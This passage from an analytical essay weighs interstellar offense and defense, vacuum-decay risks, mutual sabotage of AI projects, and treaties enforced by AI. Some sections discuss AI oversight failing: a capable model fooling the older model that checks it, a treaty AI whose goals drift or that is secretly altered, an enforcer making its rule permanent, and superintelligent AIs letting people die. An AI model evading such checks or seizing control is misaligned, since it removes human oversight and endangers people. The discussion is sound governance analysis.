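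- **Steering.** If the projectile's thrusters can change its sideways speed by 10 kilometers per second, a defender at one light-hour must push about five times as hard. From one light-year, it must push 35,000 times as hard, because the thrusters have so long to correct the course.
- **Decoys.** If the defender cannot tell one real projectile from 999 decoys, it may have to push all of them. But heavy decoys take as much energy to launch as real projectiles, and light ones would swerve more when pushed, which might give them away.
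- **Late detection.** By the time light from a projectile reaches the defender, the projectile has covered most of the remaining distance. To hit it at one light-hour, a defender at the target must see it 19 light-hours away. If it travels at 99% of light speed, the defender must see it 199 light-hours away.

At one light-hour, steering and decoys together would raise the ratio from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to about 0.15, which still favors the defender. Late detection is more dangerous, since it can leave no time to push the projectile aside. The lasers also need to be well off to one side, because a beam from the target would mostly slow the projectile.

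The calculation leaves out a large advantage for the defender. A laser that boiled material off one side of the projectile would push it thousands of times harder per joule than light alone does. Even the 2 × 10¹¹ joules in the first row are more than 20 times the energy needed to vaporize a ton of iron.

Attackers could still overwhelm the defenses by sending enough projectiles at once. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the Sun's whole output would be enough to deflect about 100 billion of these projectiles every second. Millidge expects a defense built around one star to handle hundreds or thousands a second, so it would probably reach the limits of its tracking and aiming before it ran out of energy.

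### Ships that have to stop

Conquering a galaxy requires ships that can slow down when they arrive. Projectiles can destroy things, but a predatory attacker eventually has to land machines there to gain anything.

Lasers at home can accelerate a ship, but the ship must carry its own means of stopping. Suppose its engine expels exhaust at 10% of light speed, far faster than any existing rocket's. To stop from 90% of light speed, each ton that arrives needs about 2.5 million tons of ship and fuel at the start of braking. From 50% of light speed, it needs 243 tons. From 10%, it needs less than 3, but at that speed the trip from Andromeda takes 25 million years.

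The critique notes that a ship could brake without fuel with a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas between galaxies. But a sail would give off radiation as it slowed the ship, and a rocket would point its exhaust at the defender. Millidge expects braking to last thousands of years, during which the defender could see and attack the fleet. Any ships that survived would have to build an industry from nothing, next to a civilization that had been using the best resources for millions of years.

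The attacker's best plan would therefore begin with years of observation and a surprise strike. The attacker would launch projectiles at 90% of light speed about 280,000 years before firing its lasers, so that both arrived together. The first targets would be industry, sensors and defensive lasers. More waves would follow, but the attacker could not see the results of the first strike until 2.5 million years after it landed. If the defenses collapsed, small self-replicating machines could get through, multiply and build lasers much closer to their targets.

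### The price of being hard to hit

A defender can't wait for an attack and then scatter, because lasers give no warning. It has to live in a dispersed way all the time, and Millidge describes what this would involve:

- taking hydrogen out of stars and giving it to billions of habitats as fusion fuel
- moving habitats and other large structures at random every few thousand years
- treating anything near a star or the central black hole as expendable
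- keeping spare industry cold and hidden, with backup copies of minds
- running overlapping networks of sensors and lasers, plus weapons for retaliation.

Attacking such a civilization would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog", because dispersal leaves nothing worth a concentrated attack. According to the critique, dispersal cannot hide how much energy a civilization uses, because habitats burning the same fuel give off the same total heat wherever they are. Millidge also suggests sheltering behind a black hole, but this would be unreliable because light passing just outside the hole bends around it and can come to a focus on the far side.

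The defender loses some energy by moving its habitats and by doing without large, fixed collectors, which would otherwise be the most efficient way to use a star. Spreading out also slows communication. A signal can cross a computer the size of Earth in about 0.04 seconds but takes a year to travel between habitats a light-year apart. A mind that depends on fast communication between its parts has to be compact, and a large compact mind is an attractive target.

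In online discussions of space warfare, one commenter calls this a major argument against defense dominance. If the most efficient structures are soft targets because they cannot move quickly enough, a defender has to give up whatever those structures would have added in order to be safe. If dispersal cut a galaxy's useful output by 30%, for example, the defender would lose that output even if nobody ever attacked and each projectile took very little energy to deflect.

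This kind of loss does not by itself force an owner to acquire more galaxies, because the owner loses a fraction of what it has, and owning twice as much would mean losing twice as much. The loss would also grow only slowly with the enemy's strength. If the laser were 100 times as powerful, a habitat would need to move ten times as fast to dilute the beam to the same intensity, or 1 kilometer per second instead of the 100 meters per second in the earlier example.

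Millidge thinks war between two mature civilizations would rarely be worthwhile. An AI that wanted only paperclips, for example, would make more of them by using its own galaxy than by using its resources to invade another. But a destructive attacker might bombard its neighbor forever, using a small but noticeable part of its own energy. Other civilizations could see the war and might intervene, though they too would need millions of years to arrive.

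### Closer neighbors are more dangerous

Most owners' nearest rivals would probably live in the same galaxy. Millidge thinks defense would still have an advantage there, but only a small one. Attackers' targeting information would be years or centuries old instead of millions of years old, and defenders would find it harder to pick out incoming projectiles among ordinary traffic.

The table repeats the earlier calculation for attackers at other distances. A habitat changes its velocity by 100 meters per second, and the attacker spreads its beam over everywhere the habitat could be:

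| Attacker | Age of its information on arrival | How far the habitat may have moved | Brightness of the beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁵ watts, 2.5 million light-years away | 5 million years | 1.7 light-years | 0.09 times sunlight on Earth |
| 10³⁵ watts, 50,000 light-years away | 100,000 years | 0.03 light-years | 235 times sunlight |
| One Sun's output, 1,000 light-years away | 2,000 years | 6 billion km | 0.002 times sunlight |
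| One Sun's output, 10 light-years away | 20 years | 63 million km | 22 times sunlight |

A rival that controlled half the galaxy, or just a single neighboring star, could burn a habitat without knowing exactly where it was. If the habitat moved ten times as fast, the beam would be a hundred times dimmer. That would save the habitat in the last row, but the one in the second row would still get more than twice as much light as Earth gets from the Sun.

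Owners inside one galaxy therefore need to move faster and more often than galaxies at war with each other. They might also have to agree on who may build large lasers, which is difficult because a laser that sends power to a distant colony looks much like a weapon. On the other hand, a galaxy divided among many owners might contain few attackers able to use 10³⁵ watts, and the single star 1,000 light-years away is no threat to a moving habitat.

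### How confident people are about defense dominance

Nobody has tested any of this, so estimates of who would have the advantage are personal judgments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that space combat favors defenders in most respects. Greenblatt reasons that whoever reaches some resources first can defend them with a small fraction of what those resources yield, unless an attacker is willing to send far more. On this view, allowing locust-like agents to compete freely would lose perhaps 20% of the future's value on average.

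Lukas Finnveden thinks offense is less than 50% likely to dominate, because a distant attacker has to concentrate energy on a tiny area and the defender can make this harder by moving unpredictably. Finnveden calls this just one argument and is not very confident in it.

Other writers are more doubtful. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is surprised by how often people say they are confident that space warfare favors defense. Carlsmith is not an expert on the physics and gives no probability. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that offense will win once technology reaches its limits, which Stone has found to be a minority view. Stone notes that countries took thousands of years to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour.

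This disagreement is partly about what defense has to achieve. Greenblatt means that owners need few resources to protect what they have from others who want it. Nuclear weapons could destroy a country without giving the attacker anything it could use, so they are poor evidence against that claim. They are much better evidence for Stone's concern that a civilization might not survive someone who wants to destroy it.

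Millidge's case seems strongest for prepared civilizations in separate galaxies and much weaker for neighbors around nearby stars. It also assumes that the two sides are equally advanced. If one side had better technology, or if future physics allowed new weapons, the calculations could be irrelevant. The 80% and "below 50%" estimates rely on similar reasoning about distance and movement, so the agreement between two people is weaker evidence than if they had used different arguments.

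### Weapons that might allow no defense

Some possible weapons would spread by themselves, so an attacker would not need to aim at each target. The most extreme is vacuum decay. The fields that fill space may be in a metastable vacuum, a state that lasts a very long time even though a lower-energy state exists. If any region fell into the lower state, a bubble would expand from it at nearly the speed of light, changing the effective laws of physics and destroying everything it reached. Moving habitats at random would not protect them, and nobody would see the bubble before it arrived.

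For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues asked 105 physicists to estimate how likely this is, and 20 replied. Their average estimate was a 45.6% chance that the vacuum is metastable. Many said that the Standard Model, the best-tested theory of particles, predicts metastability but may fail at the very high energies involved.

The physicists then estimated the chance that unlimited technology could trigger the decay if the vacuum is metastable. The reported average was 18.8%, but eleven said 0% and five said 90% or more. If five of the 20 answers were at least 90%, the average would be at least 22.5%, so the reported figure is probably a little too low. Multiplying the averages for the two questions gives a chance of around 10% that someone could ever cause vacuum decay, while Greenblatt guesses about 40%.

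Several of the physicists who said 0% argued that if the decay could be triggered, it would already have happened in the hot early universe or in some violent natural event since. Those who gave answers near 100% replied that a determined civilization could eventually do anything that physics allows, perhaps with a particle accelerator as wide as a star or with artificial black holes. Finnveden doubts this principle. Physics can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

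Self-replicating weapons are more certain to be possible. Stone imagines someone releasing machines that copy themselves from star to star, destroy every civilization they find, and redesign themselves to defeat each defense. Stone cannot think of any defense against them and estimates a 75% chance that they could end a galaxy-wide civilization. Finnveden replies that advanced civilizations could probably find and destroy the machines before there were too many. That depends on how soon anyone noticed them, as with a hidden factory in the Solar System.

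Stone's list also includes strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact, and artificial changes to the constants of physics. Stone gives strange matter a 20% chance of being real and changes to the constants a 10% chance. These estimates are guesses, but Stone thinks it is extremely likely that at least one threat on the list is real and could end a galactic civilization.

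Spreading out protects people from disasters that stay in one place, such as an asteroid impact. But if one settlement can start something that destroys all the others, every additional independent settlement is another possible source of the disaster. Suppose each one has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of starting such an event:

| Independent settlements | Chance of at least one event in a million years | Average time until the first |
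|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 100 billion years |
| 1,000 | 1% | 100 million years |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 million years |
| 100 million | Nearly 100% | 1,000 years |

This is why Stone expects interstellar travel to be so dangerous without very strong government. The conclusion depends on the settlements being independent and on the risk staying constant. If every settlement had the same reliable AI system watching for these weapons, a million settlements might be hardly more dangerous than one. If the risk halved every century, the expected number of events over all time would be only twice the number in the first century. One commenter on Stone's essay argued that a superintelligent AI would control the physical world before anyone reached another star. Stone answered that the first ship might leave before the AI took control, although a faster one could probably catch up with it.

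Vacuum decay would give its user no resources, so an attacker seeking resources would normally have no reason to cause it. The danger would come from accidents, threats and people who preferred an empty universe to the existing one. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end enormous suffering across the galaxy.

Owning more resources, even 99% of all stars, would not protect anyone from such a weapon. Fear of it would create a demand for control over what others do, possibly including limits on what they may own, and no amount of matter and energy could satisfy that demand. The expansion of space limits the danger, because the bubble could never reach the most distant galaxies.

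### First claims might last forever

If defense dominates, the first division of the stars could be nearly permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that conquest has been one of the main ways that power has changed hands. Castles and trenches protected people until new weapons overcame them. But if defense still had the advantage once everything useful had been invented, no new weapon would end that advantage. Owners could trade their stars or give them away, and those who never died could keep them indefinitely.

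The method of allocation would then matter a great deal. If whoever reached a star first could keep it, the groups with the most power when settlement began would end up with nearly everything. An auction would favor whoever was richest at the time, much like the division by present wealth described earlier. A formal procedure might be fairer, but a mistake in its design could last for billions of years.

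Sending the first ships would take little energy. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output could launch small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach. If no energy were lost, one hour of output could accelerate about 12 trillion one-kilogram craft to 90% of light speed. That is about 100 for each star in the Milky Way and each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies in Ord's count. On arrival, each craft could unload an AI system and tiny robots, which would build an industry and a radio telescope to receive further instructions. MacAskill thinks this could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up its own development.

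Defense dominance would therefore reduce the demand for resources to use in weapons, but increase the demand for territory. An owner whose galaxy was safe from a rival with a thousand galaxies would have little reason to match that rival, so less of the universe would go to weapons. But owners would have more reason to claim star systems quickly, because they could expect to keep them longer. A system held for 10 billion years could be used for 10 million times as long as one lost to conquest after 1,000 years.

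Millidge expects brief wars when two groups reach the same galaxy at nearly the same time, and stable borders afterward. If machines can double every month, a group that arrives even slightly later might find the galaxy already defended. Wiblin describes the result as a "cosmic land grab" lasting a few million years. The decisions behind it could come much earlier, since a group that feared permanent exclusion would want to launch before its rivals, whether or not anyone had agreed on how to share the stars.

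## Agreements and enforcement in a world of advanced AI

If owners can expect to keep their stars for billions of years, they have good reason to agree on rules before anyone claims a star. An agreement that reliably stopped attacks would also keep each owner's security needs from growing with its neighbors' wealth. In the same way, a householder who can count on the police pays taxes but doesn't have to hire more guards whenever the neighbor gets richer.

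### What a member would have to pay

Suppose the strongest member of an agreement holds a share L of all resources, and every other member pays a fraction t of its holdings toward a common defense. By the earlier formula for collective security, they can stop the strongest member if

t(1 − L) ≥ θL.

If nobody holds more than 1% of everything and θ is 1, dues of about 1% are enough. A member with a billionth of the universe contributes 1% of that and is as safe as anyone else. Security is then a satiable want, but only while L, the strongest member's share, stays small. If L grew to 25%, the dues would rise to 33%.

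Against a predatory attacker, punishment could take even fewer resources. Suppose an owner of a million stars is considering seizing a neighbor's only star, and would lose everything if the other members punished it. A one-in-a-million chance of punishment is enough to make the expected loss greater than the expected gain. But the other members might not be willing to fight an owner of a million stars over one star. The members of the League of Nations had to decide whether to fight after each attack, when fighting was already expensive, and they usually decided against it. An AI system might be able to commit to punishment in advance, and keep that commitment after the people who made it are gone.

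### Treaties that AI systems enforce

Forethought's essay on persistence describes how this could work, drawing on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. MacAskill begins with a single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution, then extends the method to treaties between countries:

1. Developers build an AI that understands the treaty and has enforcing it as its goal.
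2. The parties give it the means to do so. Every military and police AI must obey the treaty, watch for anyone building AI forces that don't, and refer unclear cases to the treaty AI.
3. They store copies of the treaty AI in many places, so that nobody can end the treaty by destroying one.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, the parties reload the original to check that their goals have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.
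5. Each country verifies that all of the other's military and police AIs are loyal to the treaty.

The last step would make such a treaty very different from the League of Nations, because nobody has to assemble a stronger force to stop an attacker whose own forces refuse to attack. A country could then be safe even beside one a thousand times its size.

Some of these steps are easy today, but the most important ones are not yet possible:

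| Task | Possible now? |
|---|---|
| Store copies of the treaty AI | Yes. An AI model is a file of numbers, though thieves can copy it too. |
| Give an AI the goal of enforcing a text | Not reliably. Developers can train a model to follow a text, but cannot be sure what goals it has learned. |
| Use the original to check later versions | Partly. An old model can question a new one, but a much more capable model might fool it. |
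| Verify the loyalty of a rival's military AI | No. Inspectors would have to understand a model's inner workings far better than anyone does now. |
| Show that a rival has no undeclared AI forces | No. Inspectors can find large facilities but cannot search everywhere. |

Copies protect against accidents but not against an error in the original. Suppose five copies vote on each decision, and each has an independent 1% chance of having been corrupted. The chance that a majority is corrupt is about 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 1% chance that the original learned the wrong goal, the chance of failure is still 1%, because all five copies would share the flaw.

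Imperfect verification can still help. If inspectors can guarantee that a rival has hidden no more than 1% of its resources, a member has to defend itself only against that 1%, so it needs only a hundredth as much for defense. That amount would still grow with the rival's resources, unless inspectors could find every hidden force above some fixed size, however rich the rival became.

MacAskill thinks both sides would probably want some treaties like this to avoid the losses of war and economic conflict, but he thinks the treaties need not last forever. A treaty without an end date would preserve its mistakes. For example, an AI that enforced the exact text of the 1922 naval treaty would not have stopped the race to build large cruisers.

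### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries that can't inspect a rival's AI may still be able to damage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments will sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatens to give the rival overwhelming power by producing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible measures that escalate from cyberattacks and corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centers or chip supply chains.

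If MAIM worked, a country could be safe without matching its rival's AI. It would need only enough weapons and spies to disable the rival's data centers. This resembles a second-strike capability, except that both sides' safety depends on attack being cheap. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers that give off too much heat to put underground easily. If a rich country found a way to protect its data centers, a poorer one would have to spend more to threaten them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that MAIM's supporters therefore want countries to avoid hardening their data centers and to build them in rural areas where an attack would not kill civilians.

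Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the analogy with nuclear weapons is weak in several places. Everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and it is unclear which step would justify sabotage. A rival might work in secret, or rebuild its data centers after an attack. The saboteur could also be deterred, since American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI also doubts that sabotage could stop progress, or that countries could monitor the limits they set.

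Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a different problem. A government that gives in to the threat loses its AI program, which is about what it would lose if it were sabotaged. To see how much this matters, let W be what a government would gain by finishing a superintelligence, k what it would lose by continuing and being sabotaged instead of stopping, and s the chance that sabotage succeeds. Stopping is the better choice only if

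s > W/(W + k).

If k is only the money wasted on the project, and the prize is worth 99 times as much, sabotage must succeed more than 99% of the time to deter the project. If sabotage also brings a punishment as large as the prize, a 50% success rate is enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even when it fails to deter. A determined government would have to spend resources protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also propose treating AI research done by AI systems with no human involvement as a clear warning sign. They write that, in most projections, such research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks it might take only days or weeks.

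Hendrycks and Khoja add that many criticisms of MAIM apply to any race to build superintelligence. This is partly right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, with or without a doctrine of sabotage. But other criticisms are specific to MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make it temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe it as a way to gain a few years while countries develop something more verifiable.

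*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could also reassure its rivals. A modest increase in their confidence that it would never use advanced AI to trample them might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that American promises would comfort Russia, so the reassurance would probably have to include something Russia could check.

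### How much trust an agreement needs

Rivals need less proof of each other's good behavior if neither would gain by cheating. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that neither would gain by cheating in a race to superintelligence, because the winner might provoke a war, lose control of its own AI, or end up under the rule of the few people who command it. Each government would therefore prefer not to race if it expected the other not to. They call this a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does.

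In their example, each side gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table accidentally swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make refraining the best choice in every case.) A government should then refrain if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that the other will. The first row below uses these payoffs, and the other rows show how the answer changes with different ones:

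| Payoff if both refrain | Payoff for racing alone | Payoff if both race | Payoff for being left behind | Confidence needed to refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | −9 | 91% |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |

So verification can be poor if winning the race looks almost as bad as losing it, but must be very good if winning looks attractive and losing looks like the end of the country. Governments could disagree about which case applies to them. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries falling behind in the race regularly started military conflicts, which supports their view that racing is dangerous. But a leader who believed that the country's engineers could keep control of the AI, and that its rivals were bluffing, would still expect to gain a lot by winning.

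In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. To change that decision, verification would have to lower the US estimate for China from 20% to below 10%.

Satellites can spot very large data centers, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into chips could provide further evidence. But Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often endanger the inspected country by revealing its secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect less trouble with a ban limited to superintelligence, because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary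 AI work and would not yet be part of the economy. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train a superintelligence across many small sites, or with much less computing power. It would also change if ordinary commercial models became superintelligent through a series of small improvements, because nobody could then ban the last step without inspecting the earlier ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data center by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think the shared fear of war would make such measures unnecessary. Even if they are right about governments, their reasoning would not apply to a locust-like agent, which is always in the last row of the table because it would rather grow alone than have everyone refrain.

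### A cap on holdings

In February 2026, Jordan Stone proposed limiting how much any civilization in space may own, to prevent disasters that could spread across a galaxy, such as vacuum decay. If causing one takes a huge amount of energy, the cap could be set just below that amount, whether that means one star or a million. Stone puts the probability that such disasters are possible and could destroy a galactic civilization at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day". The cap would not protect against weapons that need few resources, such as self-replicating machines.

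Stone proposed the cap for other reasons, but it could also help small owners by keeping L low. If nobody could hold more than a billionth of everything, the dues for a common defense would be tiny. The cap would be hard to enforce, and Stone considers three ways to do it.

A single enforcer could be the only party allowed to exceed the cap. Its forces would have to be spread out enough to respond quickly but concentrated enough to win. Owners could get around the cap by pooling their resources, so the enforcer might have to supervise their communications and draw their borders. Stone worries that this is "in deep tension with free will", and that the enforcer could become corrupt, change its values or cause a disaster itself.

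Owners could instead enforce the cap on one another, with several joining to contain anyone who exceeded it. This would also stop any one owner from dominating the rest. But among a billion civilizations, there would be 1,000 dissenters even if only one in a million thought the cap was foolish. If 100 of them could together gather enough energy to cause a disaster, the cap would probably fail.

Stone also considers building a monitor into every civilization's infrastructure. The monitor would look for forbidden projects, raise an alarm if it found one, and delete its records of everything else. It would have little power of its own, and might detect a project long before construction began. But somebody would still have to act on the alarm. A virus in a system that every civilization relied on could also cripple all of them at once, and a dissenter could secretly build machines without the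 monitor.

Stone now expects that space will turn out to be defense-dominant, after arguing in 2025 that offense would win. This would make owners safer from attack but would also make the cap harder to enforce. An enforcer has to overcome violators at home, where the advantage belongs to them. A violator with a share L that uses everything for defense can hold off L/θ units of attack, so the enforcer needs more than that:

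| θ | Stars an enforcer needs to overcome a violator with 100 stars |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 100 |
| 0.1 | More than 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | More than 10 million |

Even 10 million stars are only 0.01% of the Milky Way. But if stars are spaced as they are near the Sun, a region with 10 million of them is about 1,700 light-years across. An enforcer that owned every star in the region would need more than 800 years to bring its forces from the edge to the center. Enforcement would work much better with monitoring that catches violators early, because stopping an owner that had gathered only one extra star would take a small fraction of the force.

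### Torres and Ćirković on ruling across light-years

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that no common ruler could keep the peace in space, and that people should delay settling it for as long as possible. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out the argument. It starts from Hobbes's view that only a common power can keep the peace. Torres gives several reasons why settlers could not create such a power:

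- Settlers in different places would evolve or redesign themselves into different species, with emotions and ways of thinking that others could not understand.
- The distances would be too great for shared institutions, and communication could break down.
- Weapons able to cause destruction across galaxies, combined with these differences and delays, would make deterrence unreliable.

In one of Torres's scenarios, a colony comes to believe it should end all suffering by killing every creature that can suffer. Such a colony would be a destructive attacker, and threats against its property might not stop it. Torres also considers theories that countries with no ruler above them can avoid war if they are democracies or trade with one another. But distant colonies may not be democracies, and they may have nothing worth trading.

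The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, objecting in part that Torres treats all distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the Solar System. They would take years or decades to travel between nearby stars, which Ćirković compares to the delays in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. Ćirković argues that delays would cause the problems Torres describes only across a whole galaxy or between galaxies, where they would last thousands or millions of years.

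Ćirković also thinks that defenders would have an advantage of orders of magnitude. Attackers would have to cross interstellar space, the defenders could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take, and unclaimed stars would be easier to get. Even if settlers had claimed 99% of the stars in the Milky Way, at least a billion would remain. This is a good reason not to expect predatory attacks, but Torres's suffering-focused colony would not be interested in unclaimed stars.

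Ćirković also argues that aggression comes from natural selection, so digital minds that had left biology behind would probably be more peaceful. That seems too optimistic, because Herz's security dilemma applies whenever parties cannot be sure of one another, and this could be true of digital minds too. Philosophical Disquisitions makes a more modest case for peace, suggesting that isolated colonies would have little to fight about and no reason to care what neighbors 200 light-years away were doing. However, the colonies would have reason to care if those neighbors could build something that reached them.

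Every settler ship could carry a copy of the same treaty AI, which could respond to a violation at once without consulting Earth. Neither side discusses this option. It would solve much of Torres's distance problem, provided that the parties agreed on the treaty before the ships left, but a copy whose goals drifted would be harder to correct. A question and its answer would take at least 2,000 years to travel between copies 1,000 light-years apart, and such a copy could rule its region for all that time. Each region would therefore need several independent copies to watch one another.

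Ćirković's moral objection would remain even if the ruler worked perfectly. New species and clashing values could appear on Earth as well as in space, so the case against letting people diverge would justify suppressing differences here too. Ćirković blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity, and calls Torres's willingness to give up some freedom repugnant. The objection applies most strongly to a ruler that decides how people may live, and less to a treaty that only forbids attacks, since that would leave room for almost any kind of society.

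### When the enforcer becomes the threat

An enforcer strong enough to defeat any member of an agreement could also seize that member's resources. Hobbes accepted this risk because he thought life without a sovereign was worse. But a small owner could be worse off if it faced a single overwhelming rival instead of many rivals of limited strength.

The enforcer does not have to be stronger than everyone combined. Let it hold a share E. To defeat the largest member at home, it needs E to be greater than L/θ. The other parties together hold 1 − E, and can defend themselves against it if 1 − E is at least θE, which means that E is no greater than 1/(1 + θ). Between these two limits, the enforcer can defeat any one member but not all of them together:

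| Largest member's share | θ | Enforcer must hold more than | Others can resist it together if it holds no more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-millionth | 1 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| One-millionth | 0.01 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 0.1 | No enforcer is strong enough | — |

The range is wide when every member is small. It disappears when the largest member's share reaches θ/(1 + θ), which is also the share at which one owner can hold off all the others combined. Such an owner would be safe without an enforcer, but nobody could police it, even if it were secretly building a doomsday weapon. If θ is very low, many owners may reach this share.

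The enforcer must keep growing as its largest member grows, unless the agreement caps members' holdings. A cap fixes the amount of resources the enforcer needs, so the open-ended demand for security does not simply shift from the members to the enforcer. Like Bostrom's singleton, the enforcer might also keep growing just to make its control slightly more secure. The members could stop it only while they still had enough combined strength to resist.

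They would also have to use that strength in time. An enforcer that attacked members one by one, or controlled their communications, could prevent them from acting together. MacAskill describes how a temporary government could make itself permanent. Leaders who were secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20 years, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. The members might need to resist early, when the enforcer had done little wrong and resistance looked like an overreaction.

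A treaty enforced by each member's own AI forces avoids creating one dominant fleet. But if every force obeys the same treaty AI, a person who can secretly change that AI controls all of them. Katzke and Futerman see a similar danger within a single country, where the few people in charge of a superintelligence could more easily carry out a coup. They think such an AI would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that its operators could not override, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. For a treaty AI, this would mean that no single member or official could change its instructions. Members could also use treaty AIs built separately by different teams, so that changing one would not change the others. But these AIs would be more likely to interpret the treaty differently.

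### Outlawing locust-like agents

Controlling agents' values is harder than forbidding attacks. A party to an agreement could obey every rule about borders and weapons while creating an agent that wanted only to grow, and that agent might break the rules later. Some writers therefore want agreements to prevent such agents from existing, though Carlsmith warns that this could require a dangerous amount of control.

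To enforce the ban, someone would have to examine the goals of every new powerful mind. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely, so the inspectors might have to examine existing people too. The tools would also be valuable to a tyrant. MacAskill points out that a dictator who could design the population would not need to watch it, because nobody would ever want to rebel.

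Ryan Greenblatt guesses that free competition with locust-like agents would lose about 20% of the future's value. His guess allows a rough comparison with the danger of enforcing a ban on such agents. Suppose a ban would prevent that whole loss, but its enforcers might set up a permanent tyranny that destroyed everything of value. The ban would be worth having only if the chance of tyranny were below 20%. If the tyranny would destroy only half of the value, the chance could be as high as 40%.

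A treaty could avoid much of this risk by regulating what agents do. It could forbid burning stars to spread faster, sending probes into unclaimed galaxies without permission, or building weapons above a certain size. Inspectors could check compliance from outside, without reading any agent's mind. Such a treaty would work less well against an agent that complied only until it was too strong to stop, but a cap on each agent's holdings would make it harder to become that strong.

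The offense-defense balance affects both how useful a ban is and how dangerous it would be. If θ is very low, a locust-like agent can't take its neighbors' stars, and a treaty about unclaimed space may be enough. If θ is high, one such agent could threaten everyone, so the case for a ban is stronger. A high θ would also make the ban easier to enforce but more dangerous, because an enforcer could break into anyone's territory as easily as a violator's.

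## Whether people with a small share would be safe

Suppose people together agree to live on one-millionth of all resources, about 240,000 stars per person, while AI systems or a few very rich people hold the rest. They could not hold off an attacker willing to use all its resources unless θ were extremely low. Their safety would depend on whether anyone stronger wanted to harm them, and on who made and enforced the rules.

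### Why the powerful might leave them alone

If one owner held everything except a millionth of all resources, it could gain only that millionth by robbing everyone else. If its victims could destroy a millionth of everything before they lost, perhaps by wrecking their own property, an attacker that wanted only resources would gain nothing, even if it was certain to win.

The AIs might also have no reason to mistreat people. Farm animals suffer because people profit from them, and conquerors have profited from the labor of the conquered. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that superintelligent AIs would have no such use for humans. Once they had a secure lead, they could protect people with a tiny fraction of their resources, so even slight goodwill might be enough to make them do it. Most people would not let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it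 were safe and took very little, and training on human writing might give AIs at least that much concern for us.

Critics reply that billionaires don't give $90 to everyone who would like it. For someone with $200 billion, $90 is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of their fortune, the same fraction of the Sun's light that Earth receives. Defenders answer that billionaires face countless requests of that size, while there is only one humanity to preserve, and that people do spend money on saving endangered species.

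The comparison may understate how much an AI would have to give up to spare people at the beginning. When AIs first started to expand, nearly all the factories would be on Earth, and an impatient AI might not want to work around the people living there. It could store scans of their brains instead. The essay's author concedes in the comments that an AI could let everyone die, including people with a small share, and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

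One commenter argues that an arrangement in which AIs keep people alive but give them little influence is fragile, because people would die out if AIs valued them slightly less than other uses of the same resources, and AIs would share power with people if they valued them slightly more. The range in which the arrangement holds looks wider than that. If keeping people alive took a billionth of all resources, AIs willing to give up anything from a billionth to a hundredth would keep them alive without giving them much influence.

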